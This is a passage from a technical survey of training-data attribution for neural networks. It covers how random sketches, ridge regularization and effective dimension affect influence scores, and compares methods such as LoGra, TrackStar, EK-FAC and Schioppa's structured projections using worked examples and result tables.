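The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is about distances between gradients. An influence score also contains an inverse, and the sketch changes the matrix inside it:

sketched score = (Pg_q)ᵀ (PHPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg_i)

Suppose the curvature is 1 in each of a million directions, there is no ridge, and the query is a training example with a gradient of length 1. The full score is 1. A Gaussian sketch with k = 10,000 preserves the squared length of the gradient to within about 1.4%, which is excellent by the lemma's standards, but the sketched score is only about 0.01. The sketch maps a million directions to 10,000, so each sketched direction has the combined curvature of about a hundred original ones, and the inverse divides by that total.

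A projection can also preserve influence scores without preserving distances. If P is any invertible square matrix, then P and its inverse cancel, so (Pg_q)ᵀ(PHPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg_i) equals g_qᵀH⁻¹g_i. Such a P could stretch one coordinate a thousandfold and distort nearly every distance without changing any influence score.

### Without a ridge term, k must reach the rank

Hu and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. Let r be the rank of the curvature matrix H, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. (When r is less than d, H has no inverse, so the theorem uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and leaves the other directions at zero.) For gradients within those r directions, the sketched score without a ridge equals the full score if P sends no nonzero combination of the directions to zero. This condition requires k ≥ r, and a Gaussian sketch of that size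 meets the condition with probability one.

When k is less than r, no error bound below 100% can hold for every gradient in the span. P has fewer coordinates than the span has dimensions, so it must send some nonzero gradient g in the span to zero. The full score of g with itself is positive, but its sketched score is zero, an error of 100%. This happens even at k = r − 1, although for far fewer gradients than at k = 10.

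In a network with more parameters than training examples, r is usually close to n, so a million training examples would need k of about a million. At two bytes per number, the sketches alone would take 2 TB, compared with 8 GB at k = 4,096.

### With a ridge term, k depends on the effective dimension

Because a ridge caps the weight of flat directions, the sketch no longer has to preserve them all. The effective dimension counts the directions that still matter, with λ_j as the curvature in direction j:

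d_λ = Σ λ_j/(λ_j + λ)

A direction adds almost 1 to this sum when λ_j is much larger than λ, one half when λ_j = λ, and almost nothing when λ_j is much smaller than λ.

Suppose 5,000 eigenvalues fall off as 1/j², from 1 down to 0.00000004, and λ = 0.0001. Direction 1 then adds 0.9999 to the effective dimension, direction 100 adds 0.5 and direction 1,000 adds 0.0099, for a total of about 155 over all directions. The first hundred directions contribute about half of that total, and the last four thousand contribute only about 8. Lowering λ a hundredfold, to 0.000001, raises the effective dimension to about 1,370, and raising λ to 0.01 lowers it to about 15.

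The value of λ has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the curvature. The matrix in Han and colleagues' formula is a sum over all 1,005,520 segments, whereas H here is an average, so their λ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10⁻⁸ here. With a ridge, the scale of P also matters, because doubling every entry of P has the same effect as dividing λ by four.

The main result of Hu and colleagues is that k of order d_λ/ε² suffices. More precisely, if k is at least a constant times (d_λ + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of gradients g and g′ in the span of H satisfies

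|sketched score − full score| ≤ ε · √(gᵀH⁻¹g) · √(g′ᵀH⁻¹g′),

where H⁻¹ again stands for the pseudoinverse. Neither d nor r appears in the requirement. The theorem covers Gaussian, random-sign and other sketches with independent rows. (Sketches that compress a layer from two sides need a separate bound.)

The proof takes five steps:

1. Write each gradient as g = H^(1/2)y. The full score becomes yᵀH(H + λI)⁻¹y′. A short rearrangement turns the sketched score into yᵀG(G + λI)⁻¹y′, where G = H^(1/2)PᵀPH^(1/2). Since PᵀP is the identity matrix on average, G is a noisy copy of H.
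2. Shrink each direction j by the factor √(λ_j/(λ_j + λ)). Steep directions keep nearly their full length and flat ones almost vanish. The squares of these factors add up to d_λ.
3. By a standard result on random matrices, the k that preserves all squared lengths in this shrunken space depends on that sum and not on the number of directions. A k of order d_λ/ε² keeps the error below ε/2.
4. Undo the shrinking. In every direction, G + λI now lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2 times H + λI.
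5. The inverses of these two matrices therefore differ by at most ε/λ. Because H(H + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(H + λI)⁻¹, the matrices in the two scores differ by λ times that amount, which is at most ε.

Step 4 allows a smaller k because it controls the error in H + λI instead of H. Suppose a direction has curvature 0.000001 and the sketch makes it ten times too large. With λ = 0.0001, the sum that the formula inverts rises only from 0.000101 to 0.00011. A more conventional proof would require accurate curvature in every direction, however flat, and would need k of order r/ε².

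Hu and colleagues also show that no general guarantee for Gaussian sketches can allow a sketch size k smaller than d_λ/ε². Their hard case is a matrix with curvature λ in a large number K of directions and nearly zero curvature in the rest. If k is at most K/ε², the error reaches ε/32 for some gradient with probability at least 1/32. This is a worst-case result, so a smaller sketch may be enough for a matrix with a different spectrum.

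The upper bound's guarantee can be weak because the right-hand side of the inequality contains the scores of g and g′ with themselves without a ridge, which can be much larger than the scores an analyst computes. In the 1/j² example, suppose H is the empirical Fisher matrix of 5,000 training examples. Each training gradient then has a ridge-free score of 5,000 with itself, while its average score with itself at λ = 0.0001 is the effective dimension, 155. Setting ε = 0.1 would allow an error of 500, over three times that average. To guarantee an error below 10% of the average, ε would have to be about 0.003, and k would have to be in the millions. The theorem therefore shows which quantity k should scale with, but a usable multiple has to be found by experiment.

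### Leakage from outside the training gradients

All of this assumes that the gradients lie in the span of H. If H is the empirical Fisher matrix, every training gradient does, because H is built from those gradients. The gradient of a query on unseen text usually has one part inside the span and another perpendicular to every training gradient.

The perpendicular part contributes nothing to the full score, with or without a ridge, but it can affect the score after projection because a sketch of fewer than d dimensions does not keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Hu and colleagues call this false influence leakage.

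The smallest case has one training gradient, (1, 0), and the query gradient (0, 1). The curvature matrix has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the true influence is 0. A sketch that adds the two coordinates maps both vectors to 1. The projected curvature is also 1, so with λ = 0.1 the score is 1/1.1 = 0.91. If the sketch had subtracted the second coordinate from the first, the score would have been −0.91. Leakage thus has a random sign, and averaging over independent sketches reduces it. Within a single sketch, though, it can move a whole group of similar training examples up or down the ranking together.

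Hu and colleagues prove that leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but their bound has two weaknesses. First, it requires k of order r/ε², so the sketch size again depends on the rank r for exactly the queries that analysts care about. Second, the bound on the false score is ε times the lengths of the two vectors times (1/λ + 2λ_max/λ²), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. That last factor is about 200 million in the 1/j² example, which makes the bound too loose to predict how much leakage to expect. Leakage therefore also has to be measured by experiment.

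### Experiments and a rule for choosing k

Hu and colleagues measured the error on three small tasks: a logistic regression and a small multilayer network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 on the two-class photo set CIFAR-2. Each task had 500 held-out queries and 5,000 training examples, so the rank was at most 5,000. They used a sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform and repeated every measurement with five independent draws of it.

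The eigenvalues fell quickly in all three tasks, so d_λ was far smaller than the rank at moderate λ. Error was divided by the same self-scores as in the theorem, and its 95th percentile was measured for each setting. This percentile began to fall once k was about as large as d_λ. It fell even though the queries were held out and the errors therefore included leakage. This is better evidence than the leakage bound, but only for models that are tiny by current standards.

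Increasing λ can lower this error without making the scores more useful. As λ grows, the full score and the sketched score both shrink toward zero, and so does the difference between them, while the self-scores in the denominator stay the same. A very large λ therefore brings the error close to zero, but it also discards the curvature information that made influence scores better than plain inner products. When Hu and colleagues measured LDS instead, the best λ was usually an intermediate value.

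They therefore recommend choosing λ before k:

1. With a generous k and a small validation set, try a range of λ and keep the one that does best on the measure that matters, such as LDS.
2. Hold that λ fixed, calculate d_λ, and set k to between 10 and 100 times d_λ.

In their experiments, a multiple in this range was enough to come close to the best LDS available. For the 1/j² example with λ = 0.0001, this range puts k between 1,550 and 15,500. Storage grows in proportion to k, so the upper end takes ten times as much storage as the lower end, and it also exceeds the rank of 5,000.

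For 5,000 examples, d_λ can be calculated from the eigenvalues of a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix of inner products between gradients. For millions of examples that matrix is too large, and an analyst would have to use the eigenvalues of the small matrix PHPᵀ instead. The resulting estimate can never exceed k, so a value close to k is a sign that the sketch is too small to measure the effective dimension.

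The rule keeps the sketched score close to the full score with the same ridge, but it doesn't ensure that the full score predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining. Hu and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the flat directions may be important for that prediction. A sketch can lose these directions because the ridge already suppresses them.

### Choosing λ without retraining

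Choosing λ by LDS requires retraining, which people use influence scores to avoid. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies how much hyperparameters such as λ matter and looks for a way to choose λ that takes less computation.

They computed LDS from 50 retrained models on three tasks: MNIST with a small multilayer network, CIFAR-2 with a ResNet-9, and Wikipedia text with GPT-2. Most of the methods they tried were sensitive to at least one setting. For influence functions that approximate the inverse iteratively, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best values also differed between tasks. For example, scores from the model after 5 epochs of training worked best on MNIST but did poorly on CIFAR-2.

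Wang and colleagues also explained why Park and colleagues had seen TRAK's LDS fall at large k. TRAK did poorly at k = 8,192 with little or no ridge regularization, but once Wang and colleagues tuned λ, a larger k gave a better LDS.

Their method for choosing λ needs only the finished model. For a query gradient a, compute

t_m = aᵀ (H + λI)⁻ᵐ H a for m = 1, 2 and 3, and then ξ = t_2/√(t_1 · t_3).

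One can choose the λ that brings the average of ξ over a set of validation queries closest to 0.5. For projected gradients, a version of the same formula uses the projected matrix.

The indicator ξ measures how evenly the damped curvatures λ_j + λ are spread over the directions that the query uses. If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, the damped curvatures are all nearly equal, ξ is close to 1, and the influence score is close to a plain inner product. If λ is tiny and the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, ξ can be close to 0 and the flattest directions dominate. With two directions of equal weight in t_2, ξ = 0.5 means one damped curvature is about 14 times the other. The rule therefore selects a ridge between the two extremes.

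The theory behind it is only partial. Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth measure related to LDS increases with λ whenever ξ is below a certain threshold. Because that threshold depends on retrained models, they replaced it with the constant 0.5, which they chose because it worked in all their tests. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ changes quickly with λ in that region.

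Tests of the rule covered six settings, with k of 512 or 4,096 or no projection, on MNIST, CIFAR-2 and a model that generates piano music. The selected λ generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0 and was often close to the best possible. No single percentile of the eigenvalues worked well as λ in every setting. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the analysis concerns a slightly different score. The evidence for language models is limited because the six settings did not include GPT-2, and LDS was the only metric used.

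### Does this agree with the k/d result?

In Tong and colleagues' analysis of TRAK, projection multiplies related scores by k/d and unrelated ones by √(k/d), so the sketch size k must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, d. The bound with ridge regularization does not contain d.

Much of the gap comes from their assumption that the curvature matrix is well conditioned, with similar curvature in every direction. The rank is then d, and the effective dimension stays close to d until λ is comparable to the curvature. Without a ridge, Hu and colleagues give no guarantee for such a matrix when k < d, and the k/d result describes the error in that range. The earlier example with a million equal directions is such a case, and its score fell from 1 to 0.01, which is k/d.

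A result from random matrix theory connects this case to the more realistic ones. *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse* (2022) proves that for large matrices, sketching before inverting acts on average like a larger ridge. A sketched score with ridge λ behaves like a full score with some ridge μ, where

λ = μ(1 − d_μ/k)

and d_μ is the effective dimension at μ. If λ = 0 and k is below the rank, this reduces to d_μ = k. A sketch without a ridge term thus behaves, on average, like the full score with whatever ridge makes the effective dimension equal to k.

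Now suppose all d eigenvalues equal c. Then d_μ = dc/(c + μ), and setting this equal to k gives c + μ = cd/k. The weight of each direction falls from 1/c to k/(cd), which is the factor k/d again. (The factor √(k/d) for unrelated gradients comes from random scatter around the average, which this equation leaves out.)

Sketching does much less damage when the eigenvalues fall off quickly, because directions with curvature well above μ keep nearly their full weight. In the 1/j² example, a sketch with k = 155 and no ridge acts on average like the full score with λ = 0.0001. The same reasoning can explain why TRAK did well on the BERT model with a k of only 4,000. If the model's spectrum falls off in a similar way, the sketch acted roughly like a ridge strong enough to leave 4,000 effective dimensions, rather than shrinking every influence by k/d. This fits Park and colleagues' suggestion that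 a small k acts as regularization.

The equation gives a sense of what the rule of 10 to 100 times d_λ achieves. For the 1/j² example with λ = 0.0001 and d_λ = 155, it works out as follows:

| k | k/d_λ | Equivalent ridge μ |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0.00026 |
| 500 | about 3 | 0.00014 |
| 1,550 | 10 | 0.00011 |
| 15,500 | 100 | 0.000101 |

A sketch ten times the effective dimension adds about 10% to the ridge, and one a hundred times the effective dimension adds about 1%. An analyst can partly compensate for a smaller sketch by lowering λ. At k = 500, setting λ to about 0.00007 would bring the equivalent ridge back to 0.0001, so a λ tuned at one k may not suit another. Lowering λ corrects only the average, and individual scores still scatter around it, more so when k is small.

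The equation makes the music model's reversal more puzzling, because sketches of 2,048 or 4,096 coordinates for a million segments should already have acted like a substantial ridge at λ = 0. The random scatter may have swamped the scores, or the projected matrix may have been so close to singular in a few directions that rounding errors dominated there. Any ridge would suppress those directions, which would fit the flat scores from λ = 0.01 to 100. The eigenvalues of the projected matrix would help distinguish these explanations.

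Tong and colleagues still get the factor k/d in their calculation with a ridge for d > n, which leaves an apparent contradiction. But they add λI to the full matrix before projecting it, so the small matrix contains λPPᵀ, where Hu and colleagues have λI. When d is much larger than k, PPᵀ is close to d/k times the identity, which makes the ridge larger by about that factor (27,500 for the BERT model). Tong and colleagues' argument also requires the full matrix to be well conditioned once the ridge is added. With more parameters than examples, most directions have no curvature, so λ would have to be comparable to the largest eigenvalue, far above the values that Wang and colleagues found useful relative to the spectrum. The formula that Han and colleagues used for TRAK adds λI after projection, so the effective dimension is the better guide to the sketch size it needs.

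## LoGra and TrackStar: projecting each layer from two sides

A sketch whose dimension k is at least ten times the effective dimension is hard to compute with a dense random matrix, because the matrix needs k entries for every model parameter. Two methods from 2024, LoGra and TrackStar, avoid that matrix by using the structure of gradients in linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters.

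### Projecting the two factors of a gradient

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. For token t, let x_t be the input activation and y_t = Wx_t the output. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, supplies the layer with a vector b_t, which describes how the loss would change with each entry of y_t. The weight in row i and column j multiplies entry j of the input and affects only entry i of the output, so its gradient is entry i of b_t times entry j of x_t. For the whole layer and the whole text, this gives

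G = Σ_t b_t x_tᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, a matrix containing every product of one entry of b_t and one entry of x_t. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, G has 16.8 million entries, but each token's term depends on only 8,192 numbers.

Two-sided projection shortens the two vectors separately. Draw a random matrix P_out with 64 rows for b_t and another, P_in, with 64 rows for x_t. Then

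P_out G P_inᵀ = Σ_t (P_out b_t)(P_in x_t)ᵀ.

The right-hand side gives the same result as projecting G, without ever forming G. For example, let b = (3, −1) and x = (1, 2), whose outer product has the entries 3, 6, −1 and −2. Let P_out add the two entries of b, and let P_in subtract the second entry of x from the first. Projecting the two vectors and multiplying the results gives 2 × (−1) = −2, and projecting the outer product gives 3 − 6 − 1 + 2 = −2.

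For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the result is a 64 × 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices have 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries and take up 1 MB in half precision. A single dense matrix projecting 16.8 million dimensions to 4,096 would have about 69 billion entries and take up 137 GB. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the two-sided projection takes about 0.5 billion multiplications. The dense projection would take 69 billion, plus 17 billion to form G.

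The two-sided map acts on the flattened gradient as the Kronecker product P_in ⊗ P_out, whose entries are the products of each entry of P_in with each entry of P_out. It is as large as the dense matrix but is built from only 524,288 independent random numbers, which makes it less accurate.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The outer products also give a compact approximation of the curvature. One token's flattened gradient is x ⊗ b, and its contribution to the layer's Fisher matrix is (xxᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ). Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC as a way to train networks faster. It replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

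F ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of xxᵀ and S is the average of bbᵀ.

For the example layer, F has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Inverting F requires inverting only A and S, and applying the inverse to a gradient matrix G gives S⁻¹GA⁻¹.

Adding a ridge term complicates the inversion because, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out, A ⊗ S + λI is no longer a Kronecker product. The inverse can still be applied exactly by rotating the gradient matrix into the eigenbases of A and S, dividing each entry by s_i a_j + λ, where s_i and a_j are the matching eigenvalues, and rotating back.

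K-FAC is inaccurate when large inputs tend to occur with large or small backpropagated gradients. Suppose a layer has one input, x, and one output, with backpropagated gradient b. Half of the tokens have x = 3 and b = 1, and the other half have x = 1 and b = 3. The averages of x² and b² are both 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature, which is the average of x²b², as 5 × 5 = 25. The correct value is 9, because x²b² is 9 for every token.

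EK-FAC corrects this number by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors but replacing each product s_i a_j with the measured average square of the rotated gradient's entry, which is 9 in the example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the resulting matrix is provably at least as close to the layer's true curvature matrix as K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared errors. Both methods still treat the gradients of different layers as uncorrelated, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. In tests against retrained models, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) traced most of the lost attribution accuracy to the Kronecker factorization within layers, and eigenvalue correction recovered only part of what was lost.

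EK-FAC makes the curvature matrix manageable but doesn't shorten the gradients, so an analyst still has to recompute them for each new batch of queries.

### LoGra

In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), which combines two-sided projection with a stored index of training gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model and k = 4,096, they calculate that two-sided projection shrinks the projection matrices from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

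Their implementation adds a small side branch to each layer, so that the output becomes

y = Wx + P_outᵀ M P_in x,

where M is a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros. The branch therefore leaves the model's output unchanged. The gradient with respect to M, however, is exactly the projected gradient P_out G P_inᵀ, so ordinary deep-learning software computes it automatically.

LoGra then builds a curvature matrix from the stored sketches. This matrix doesn't rely on K-FAC's assumption about inputs and backpropagated gradients, but it has projection error.

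Choe and colleagues tried two ways of setting P_in and P_out. The random start draws Gaussian entries. The PCA start uses the leading eigenvectors of A and S, on the reasoning that the ridge suppresses flat directions anyway. It keeps only the pairs formed from the top 64 eigenvectors on each side, which is not the same as keeping the steepest directions of the layer as a whole. If both sets of eigenvalues fall off as 1/j², the PCA start discards the pair (1, 100) and keeps the pair (64, 64), even though K-FAC's curvature for the discarded pair is about 1,700 times as large.

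LoGra was tested by retraining models on three small tasks: clothing images with a multilayer network, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, and Wikipedia text with GPT-2. Each layer had a 128 × 128 sketch, and every method was limited to one trained model. One test measured LDS. The other removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and checked whether it now misclassified the query or, for GPT-2, how much worse it predicted the text. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than TRAK, plain gradient products and similarity of internal representations, although the GPT-2 comparison did not include TRAK.

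PCA initialization beat random initialization on both image tasks but did worse on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause was their simplified K-FAC code, which did not account for a transformer applying the same weights to every token. They used random matrices for larger models.

The largest experiment scored a billion tokens of web text for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 64 × 64 sketches and one A100 GPU:

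| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Query-example pairs per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |

They estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU hours to score 256 queries. At LoGra's rate, this would take less than two hours, after about 59 hours to build the index. Much of this 6,500-fold speedup comes from scoring all 256 queries at once, whereas EK-FAC had room for only four. With four queries at a time, LoGra scored 1,600 pairs per second, still 130 times as many as EK-FAC. LoGra needs more storage in exchange, but *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) has since cut that storage by a factor of 2.3 to 20 at comparable quality.

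At this scale, Choe and colleagues judged accuracy only by reading the retrieved texts. Raw influence scores often favored outliers with very large gradients, so they divided each score by the size of the training example's gradient. For Llama and GPT2-XL, the top results generally shared a subject or style with the output. Retrieval failed more often for the smaller Pythia-1.4B. When its answer about American healthcare ended in a garbled web address, two of the top three results were blocks of image links, probably because the address dominated the query gradient.

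### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied two-sided projection to an entire pretraining set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens, and could therefore search everything the model had seen. They credit the two-sided projection to TracIn, an attribution method from 2020. Their own method, TrackStar, processes each example in five steps:

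1. Compute the loss gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings, adding up the tokens.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of its average squared value, which the optimizer already tracked during training. This is a diagonal curvature correction, and it keeps a few outlier parameters from dominating the sketch.
3. Combine the layers in groups of four, keeping attention and MLP weights separate, and project each of the 16 resulting blocks to 64 × 64. This gives 65,536 numbers.
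4. Multiply each block by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix computed from the sketches.
5. Scale the whole vector to length 1.

The score is the inner product of two such vectors, one for the query and one for the training example. Each has a factor of R^(−1/2), so the product contains the usual inverse R⁻¹.

The matrix R mixes two sources:

R = α R_eval + (1 − α) R_train.

R_train comes from the training examples and R_eval from the queries. If every query has the form "X is located in the following country", their gradients all share a component that comes from the template. With R_train alone, the search kept returning passages that resembled the template. R_eval has large values in those shared directions, so its inverse suppresses them. Chang and colleagues set α to 0.90 or 0.99, which suppressed roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

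The first test used 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some of which state the facts. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the first sentence stating each fact ranks, with 1 meaning always first. The tail-patch score is averaged over the top ten results.

| Method | MRR | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product of sketches | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
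| Unit length and R_train (close to LoGra) | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Unit length and optimizer correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Unit length and both corrections | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (as above, with mixed R) | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Sentences that state the fact | | +0.52% |

Scaling gradients to unit length improved MRR far more than any curvature correction did. On all of C4, where passages vary more in length, it raised the tail-patch score from +0.04% to +1.95%, and adding the mixed R raised it only slightly further, to +2.11%. Without scaling, long, irrelevant passages fill the top of the list because their gradients are large. But scaling can also let a short passage with a small gradient in exactly the right direction outrank a passage that affects the query more, so TrackStar's score does not estimate how much removing a passage would matter.

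BM25 was better at finding text that states a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved influenced the model more, even more than the sentences stating the fact did. Park and colleagues had seen the same difference in their deletion experiment. The model seems to have learned a general association, rather than the specific fact, from some of TrackStar's top passages. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as Alemayehu Shumye's place of death, but the top result was about an Ethiopian-American professor with the same first name. MRR rose with model size and further training, which suggests that stronger models rely more on text that states the fact. The evidence that TrackStar's top passages influence the model comes only from tail-patch scores, and researchers did not test TrackStar against retrained models until 2026.

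TRAK scored an MRR of 0.001 in this test, though it had reached 0.401 when each fact came with only 300 distractors. The low score came mainly from TRAK's factor 1 − p_i rather than from projection. The factor ruined the ranking because p_i was averaged over the whole text. Applying the factor token by token raised the MRR to 0.122.

The C4 index took up 87 TB. At 65,536 dimensions, accuracy was leveling off for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Chang and colleagues lacked the memory for a larger index.

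### The accuracy cost of a two-sided sketch

Two-sided projection needs more stored numbers than a dense sketch to reach the same accuracy, as the case of a single token shows. The token's gradient is one outer product, so the squared length of its sketch is the squared length of P_out b times that of P_in x. With 64 Gaussian rows on each side, each squared length has a relative variance of 2/64, and their product has a relative variance of (1 + 2/64)² − 1 = 0.063, or a standard deviation of 25%. A dense sketch with the same 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of 2.2%. Matching that with two-sided projection would take about 8,200 rows on each side, twice the width of the layer.

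Errors partly cancel when a gradient combines many dissimilar tokens. If the gradient is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions on each side, the standard deviation falls to 3.3%. Real gradients may be less evenly spread, since Li and colleagues find that a few directions often capture most of an example's gradient.

Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for influence scores when the curvature has K-FAC's form A ⊗ S. Without a ridge, the sketch preserves all scores only if P_in has at least as many rows as the rank of A, and P_out at least as many as the rank of S. With a ridge, let d_A be the effective dimension of A at ridge λ/s₁, and d_S that of S at ridge λ/a₁, where s₁ and a₁ are the largest eigenvalues of S and A. Up to constants and a term for the failure probability, it is enough to have

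k_in = d_A/ε² and k_out = d_S/ε², for a total of k = d_A d_S/ε⁴.

A one-sided sketch with the same error guarantee needs only d_λ/ε² numbers. Halving the allowed error therefore makes a one-sided sketch four times as large and a two-sided sketch sixteen times as large. Hu and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the structure of the two-sided sketch rather than to a loose proof, because each side has to be accurate to within ε on its own.

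The product d_A d_S can also be much larger than d_λ. Suppose A and S each have 4,096 eigenvalues that fall off as 1/j², and λ = 0.0001. Then d_A and d_S are both about 154, and their product is about 23,700, but the effective dimension of the whole layer is only about 900. Direction 100 of A matters because its curvature combined with direction 1 of S is as large as the ridge, and direction 100 of S matters because of its combination with direction 1 of A. A two-sided sketch has to keep both, so it also keeps the pair (100, 100), whose curvature is ten thousand times smaller than the ridge.

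With all constants set to 1, these are the sizes for that layer:

| ε | One-sided total | Two-sided, per side | Two-sided total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 616 | 380,000 |
| 0.1 | 90,000 | 15,400 | 237 million |

At ε = 0.1, each side would need more rows than the layer has inputs, so the bound allows no compression. The one-sided sketch is also difficult, because a dense matrix with 90,000 rows for this layer would contain 1.5 trillion entries.

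A two-sided sketch is therefore worth its extra storage when the projection is the bottleneck, for example when a dense projection matrix does not fit in memory and a rough ranking is enough. It is a worse choice when index storage is the main constraint, as with 365 million passages, or when the analyst needs small errors. In those cases, a one-sided sketch that avoids the dense matrix, such as a count sketch, may need less storage for the same accuracy.

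The bound is a guide to scaling and does not predict LoGra's error. LoGra computes curvature directly from its sketches, without assuming the form A ⊗ S. The theory also does not yet cover EK-FAC. For queries outside the span of the training data, the bound assumes that the query gradient is a single outer product, but a text's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Hu and colleagues' experiments used one-sided sketches. On small models, LoGra's results are close to those of EK-FAC, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is often tolerable in practice.

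### LoGra scores after pruning

Even when projection takes little compute, every training example needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, can reduce the compute those passes need. In October 2026, *Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder) tested whether LoGra's rankings stay similar when the model is pruned.

They pruned the MLP layers of Qwen3-4B so that at most two of every four neighboring weights remained, and left the attention layers intact. They then ranked 1,000 C4 passages for each of 100 Wikipedia queries, using the same random 64 × 64 projections on the original and pruned models. SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, is designed to preserve each layer's outputs. Their method, CACTUS, weights the errors by K-FAC's two factors, so it also accounts for backpropagated gradients. One version adds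 a rank-64 correction to each pruned matrix.

| Pruning method | Cosine with original gradient (C4) | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 0.593 | 0.628 | 40% |
| LLM-Surgeon, five rounds | 0.635 | 0.706 | 50% |
| CACTUS | 0.645 | 0.730 | 58% |
| CACTUS with rank-64 correction | 0.711 | 0.804 | 60% |

The overall ordering stays broadly the same, but even in the best case, about 20 of the 50 highest-ranked passages differ from the unpruned model's. The reference is LoGra on the unpruned model, so the experiment does not show which list better predicts the results of retraining.

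Scores with a curvature correction may be more fragile. In a separate test, Makni and colleagues removed half of the weights throughout the same model and used one-sided sketches of 8,192 numbers. With CACTUS, the rank correlation was 0.927 for plain gradient products but only 0.211 for products weighted by K-FAC's inverse. The inverse gives flat directions more weight, so small gradient changes in those directions can alter the ranking.

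Poor agreement on the top-ranked examples may not harm every use of the ranking. When a pruned version of Llama-3.2-3B and the original model each selected 5% of a fine-tuning dataset, the two selections shared 54% of their examples. Models fine-tuned on the two selections scored 49.44% and 49.54% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But a model fine-tuned on a random 5% scored 48.89%, so this benchmark is a weak test of how much accuracy the pruned model's ranking lost.

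## GraSS and other fast sketches: cutting the cost of projection

LoGra keeps its projection matrices small by using a two-sided sketch, which is less accurate. The alternative is to keep a one-sided sketch and replace the dense matrix with something faster. A dense matrix takes k × d multiplications per gradient and quickly fills a GPU's memory. When Schioppa projected GPT-2's gradients one layer at a time on a V100 GPU, the largest dense matrix that fit for a transformer layer had 128 rows. Reaching k = 4,096 took 32 rounds, or about 0.77 seconds per gradient. At that rate, projecting one layer's gradients for a million training examples would take about nine days.

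The GPU code released with TRAK regenerates the random projection matrix in pieces instead of storing it. In Schioppa's timings, it took 0.36 seconds per gradient at k = 4,096 and 15.5 seconds at k = 262,144.

### Schioppa's structured sketches

The most accurate of Schioppa's three sketches, AFFD, replaces the dense matrix with five cheap steps:

1. Flip the sign of each gradient entry at random.
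2. Multiply by a Hadamard matrix with shuffled rows.
3. Multiply each entry by its own Gaussian random number.
4. Multiply by a second Hadamard matrix, this one with shuffled columns.
5. Keep the first k entries and multiply them by √(d/k).

The first two steps spread the gradient's weight over all coordinates, as in the subsampled Hadamard transform. Without them, a gradient with a single nonzero entry would be multiplied by only one Gaussian number in step 3, and the squared length of its sketch would be scaled by the square of that number, regardless of k. Step 4 turns each entry into a random combination of all the entries, so the k entries that are kept still carry information about the whole gradient. The method needs 2d random values for any k.

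AFFD's shuffling avoids the scattered lookups that slow down the older Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform on TPUs. A large Hadamard matrix is a Kronecker product of small ones, and AFFD shuffles only within those. For a billion parameters, three factors of width 1,024 are enough, so each shuffle rearranges about 3,000 rows or columns instead of a billion.

The second sketch, AFJL, leaves out step 4. It is faster, but each output depends on a single entry of the transformed gradient. The third, QK, multiplies the gradient by a Kronecker product of small random orthogonal matrices, each cut down to its first few rows. With two factors, QK has the same structure as LoGra's two-sided map.

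For AFFD, Schioppa proves that the length of any fixed vector is preserved to within a fraction ε, except with probability at most

δ₁ + 2·exp(−C ε² k/(4 ln²(2d/δ₁))),

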